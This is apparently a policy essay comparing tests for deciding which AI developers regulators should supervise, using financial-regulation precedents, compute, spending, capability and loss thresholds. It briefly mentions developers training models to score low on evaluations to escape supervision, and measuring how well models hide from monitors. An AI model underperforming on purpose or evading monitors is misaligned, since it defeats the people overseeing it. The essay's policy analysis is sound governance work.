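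Regulators use judgement to decide which financial firms other than banks to supervise. The insurer AIG needed an enormous bailout in 2008, so Dodd-Frank created a council of regulators, chaired by the Treasury secretary, that can place a financial company under Fed supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists factors for the council to consider, such as a company's size and links to other firms, but has no formula. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife.

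MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it had assumed the distress and looked only at what would follow. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the case under President Trump. GE Capital got off the list by selling most of its business, which regulators could count as a success. By late 2018 the council had removed the other two companies, leaving the list empty.

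A threshold based on a single number is clear but crude. A score accounts for more of what makes a firm dangerous, but the firm can take steps to lower it. Officials using judgement can designate a firm that legislators never thought of, but the firm can challenge them in court. The MetLife ruling is an awkward precedent for AI because officials who designated a developer might have to show how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well.

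*Legal Considerations* describes an approach in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency fills in and updates the technical details. Agencies can move faster than Congress and usually know more about the subject. But American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so an agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model might lose in court.

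### Spending and revenue

A good test for deciding which AI developers to supervise would let companies know in advance whether it covers them. Companies would find it hard to escape supervision except by becoming safer, and the test would cover the dangerous developers without burdening many harmless ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose an entity-based rule, which would apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. They argue, in part, that compute thresholds already miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations.

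They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, should all of the computation it does for them count as training? If a large model discovers a much more efficient design and the company uses it to train a small model, should the law cover the small model too? What if human researchers contributed half of the idea? Legislators could settle each question, but different states might settle them differently. Companies would then arrange their training to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would spend their time checking compute calculations. A spending test avoids nearly all of these problems.

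The better argument is that many of the dangers concern the company rather than any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the theft of secret training methods and sabotage by an employee. A supervisor has to examine a company's security and management anyway, so it makes sense to choose companies directly. Insurance and financial regulation often work this way, because firms change their products faster than regulators can list them. A spending test would have covered OpenAI during the Hugging Face attack, however little compute went into the research model behind the attack.

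A company sets its research budget before the year begins, so it would know whether the spending test covered it. Avoiding the test would be fairly hard, since a company can't easily stay at the frontier while spending much less than its rivals. But it could disguise research spending by calling it "product development" or getting a partner to pay for it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in defining which uses of compute improve AI capabilities. They point out that the simplest definition companies can't game counts everything an AI company does, but they chose a narrower one, partly to leave companies free to use compute for safety research. A spending test doesn't restrict what a company does with its money, so it could use a definition close to the broadest one and include affiliates and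 partners.

This would bring in some companies that spend heavily on harmless AI, such as a carmaker working on self-driving software. The mistake would be easy to correct if the supervisor could release such companies after a short review.

Cheap but dangerous models are a bigger problem. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested, as examples, thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A company could spend $900 million on research, enough at Heim's price for seven training runs of 10^26 operations, and stay below the spending threshold. As methods improve, the same $900 million will also buy more capability each year, so a spending threshold goes out of date much as a compute threshold does. Its defenders can reply, as Heim does for compute, that capabilities nobody has seen before should come from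 the biggest spenders. That is a good answer for supervisors looking for new dangers, but it does little about models with known dangers that have become cheap to train.

The state laws use revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. Spending is a better measure, because a developer with patient investors may have almost no revenue.

### Tests of what a model can do

Officials worry about what models can do, so measuring that directly seems natural. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes one way to test whether a model could help with a biological attack. Testers ask some novices to work through a simulation of the main steps with the model and others to do so without it, then compare how often each group succeeds.

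Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of another 20 succeed with it. The model seems to have more than doubled the chance of success, but a gap of three people could easily be luck. The testers would need about 100 people in each group to reliably detect a real rise from 10 to 25 percent. Recruiting and supervising 200 people takes time and money, and the company may have a new model before the results arrive.

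Automatic benchmarks are much quicker, but Epoch AI says they tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models get nearly everything right, so a legal threshold based on the benchmark can't separate them. Epoch's Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which puts old models that took easy tests on the same scale as new ones that took hard tests. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks to score a model. It also warns that developers can make their models look better than they are by training for particular benchmarks. If a high score led to supervision by a resident team of examiners, some developers might train their models to score low instead.

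A general index also doesn't measure danger. A model could gain ten points by getting better at law and mathematics without becoming any more useful to a terrorist. Even general ability is getting harder to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

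The most serious drawback is that the results come late. By the time testers have finished, the company may have used the model internally for weeks. Testing partly trained versions would help a little. A law could also require supervision of any company whose previous model crossed the danger line. That would work for established developers, but a new company's first dangerous model would still surprise regulators.

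Someone also has to decide which models to test. A law that required every developer to run a 200-person trial would overburden small companies, while one that exempted them would need another criterion for deciding which companies are small. Capability tests are therefore useful for deciding what happens to developers that a regulator already monitors, but they are a poor way to find those developers.

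### The EU's list of criteria

The EU combines a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with judgement. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. *Legal Considerations* counts seven: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, its reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. The Commission can estimate compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training. The inputs and outputs include biological sequences, and the evaluations include how autonomously a model can work and which tools it can use. Only the criterion on business reach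 comes with a figure. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

This list could catch a model that every fixed threshold misses, such as a small model that is exceptionally good at hacking because its developer distilled it from a much larger one. It would also be hard to game, since a developer doesn't know exactly what to avoid. But for the same reason, a developer whose model is below 10^25 FLOP can't tell in advance whether the Commission will designate it. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same file. The last two criteria measure popularity, which matters if a widely used model fails but is a poor guide to whether the model could help build a weapon.

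A developer can challenge a designation in court, and after six months it can ask the Commission to reconsider. EU courts usually give the Commission wide latitude on complicated technical questions, so the Commission might find a designation easier to defend than the American council found MetLife's. Finding the model would be harder, because the Commission has to learn that a small developer's model is dangerous before it can use any of the seven criteria.

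### Limits based on training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pre-training loss, a measure between compute and capability (Pachocki, 2026). The paper includes OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

For each token of a test text, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.4, the loss is 0.92, and if p is 0.5, it is 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of e^0.69, or about 2, which means the average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

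Loss has an advantage over compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a sixth of the operations, its compute falls but the model's loss stays the same. Developers could also use scaling laws to estimate a model's loss in advance.

Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures give the loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

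Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' chains of thought. The proposal would limit development, but a law could use the same kind of limit to decide when supervision begins.

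Kaplan replied in December that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
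| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A loss threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o1 and o3, which were more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss is weak evidence that it isn't.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A supervisor relying on loss alone would have seen hardly any progress during the years when reasoning models arrived.

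A limit on loss could make things worse. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same document. One splits it into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and the other into 1,950 tokens with an average loss of 0.6. The total loss is 1,170 in both cases, but the second model's loss per token is a third lower. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any fixed limit.

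Regulators could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same text for every model. They would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it, and choose it carefully, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than poetry. This seems manageable. Accounting for reinforcement learning is much harder, because a raw predictor's loss can't measure what the model learns later.

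Faisal reports that Kaplan would instead measure how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can hide from the systems that watch it, and how far AI has sped up AI research. These measures fit the dangers better. But most of the evidence is inside the companies, so officials could more easily use these measures to adjust how strictly they supervise a developer than to decide whether to supervise it.

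### Anthropic's combined test and David Sacks's objection

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a test based on both compute and money. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP whose developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says the aim is to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and uses the money thresholds to pick out very large developers. The Next Web expected the test to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

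The low compute threshold makes the test less likely to miss an efficient model, and the money condition excludes small companies. Unlike the training-cost test in California's abandoned SB 1047, the money condition applies to the whole company, so a large company doesn't fall below it just because chips get cheaper.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that on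 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that rich companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If they come to $2 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million of sales and 0.02 percent for one with $10 billion. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $12.5 million at Heim's price, which many start-ups can already afford. But the June proposal would exempt a start-up with $50 million of sales and $100 million of research spending, however much compute it used. The objection is therefore strong only against a bill that uses a compute threshold without the proposal's condition on sales and research spending.

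Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the government could block a model only by petitioning a federal court and showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of a major disaster. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. With duties this light, a wide scope matters much less than it would if every covered company received a team of examiners.

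Sacks's figure of 10^27 seems to conflict with Anthropic's disclosure four days later that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. Both could be true if only the very largest models reach 10^27, which may include Anthropic's exceptions or other companies' models. But if legislators took 10^27 as typical of the frontier and set the line at 5 × 10^26 to be safe, they would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Those models may have used less than ten times the compute at Anthropic's proposed line, rather than the hundred times that Sacks's figure implies. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, a company could match today's 10^26 models with 10^25 operations by early 2028, so the line that Sacks considers too low could soon be too high.

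### Four invented developers

Alder is a leading developer that trains very efficiently, as Anthropic apparently does. Birch is a start-up whose one model is excellent at hacking because of heavy reinforcement learning. Cedar makes a huge video generator with no dangerous skills. Dogwood is a tiny company that distilled a hacking model from a rival's answers. The last six rows show how each test would treat them:

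| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of best model (FLOP) | 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Yearly AI revenue | $20 billion | $40 million | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $15 billion | $300 million | $1.5 billion | $20 million |
| Loss on a shared text | 0.75 | 0.90 | Not measurable | 0.95 |
| Compute above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed |
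| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Test of hacking skill | Covered, after training | Covered, after training | Not covered | Covered, if anyone tests it |
| Loss below 0.80 | Covered | Missed | Not covered | Missed |
| EU AI Act | Presumed covered | Presumed covered | Presumed covered, but can argue for an exception | Covered only if the Commission designates it |
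| Anthropic's combined test | Covered | Missed | Covered | Missed |

The American compute threshold does worst here because it covers only the harmless company. That is partly due to the numbers chosen for Alder. A developer like Alder might well have another model above 10^26, but a supervisor shouldn't have to depend on that.

The spending test and Anthropic's combined test give the same answers. The extra compute condition would help a company that spends billions on many small models, such as the carmaker. It could also let Alder escape supervision in a year or two, if Alder learned to train its best models with less than 10^25 operations. Spending alone looks safer as the main test, with a quick way out for harmless companies.

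Birch is the difficult case, and also the kind of company Sacks wants to protect. Only a capability test can distinguish it from a start-up with a harmless model. A government could ask every developer above 10^25 operations to send a short notice and the results of a few standard tests, then designate the rare company whose results were alarming. The notice would take a harmless start-up perhaps a few days of work. Birch could still cheat on the tests, so officials would need the right to repeat them.

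None of the tests in the table is a practical way to supervise Dogwood. There could be hundreds of companies like it, many of them abroad, and officials would usually learn of one only after it released its model. They would do better to ask Alder, which they already supervise, how it stops customers from copying its models' skills.

The MetLife case suggests how to write the power to designate a company like Birch. Congress could say expressly that officials must show what a model can do and how much harm could follow, but don't have to estimate how likely the harm is. It could also say whether they must weigh the cost to the company. Supervision should begin without waiting for any lawsuit to end, because MetLife's case took more than a year to decide, and Birch might replace its model several times in that period.
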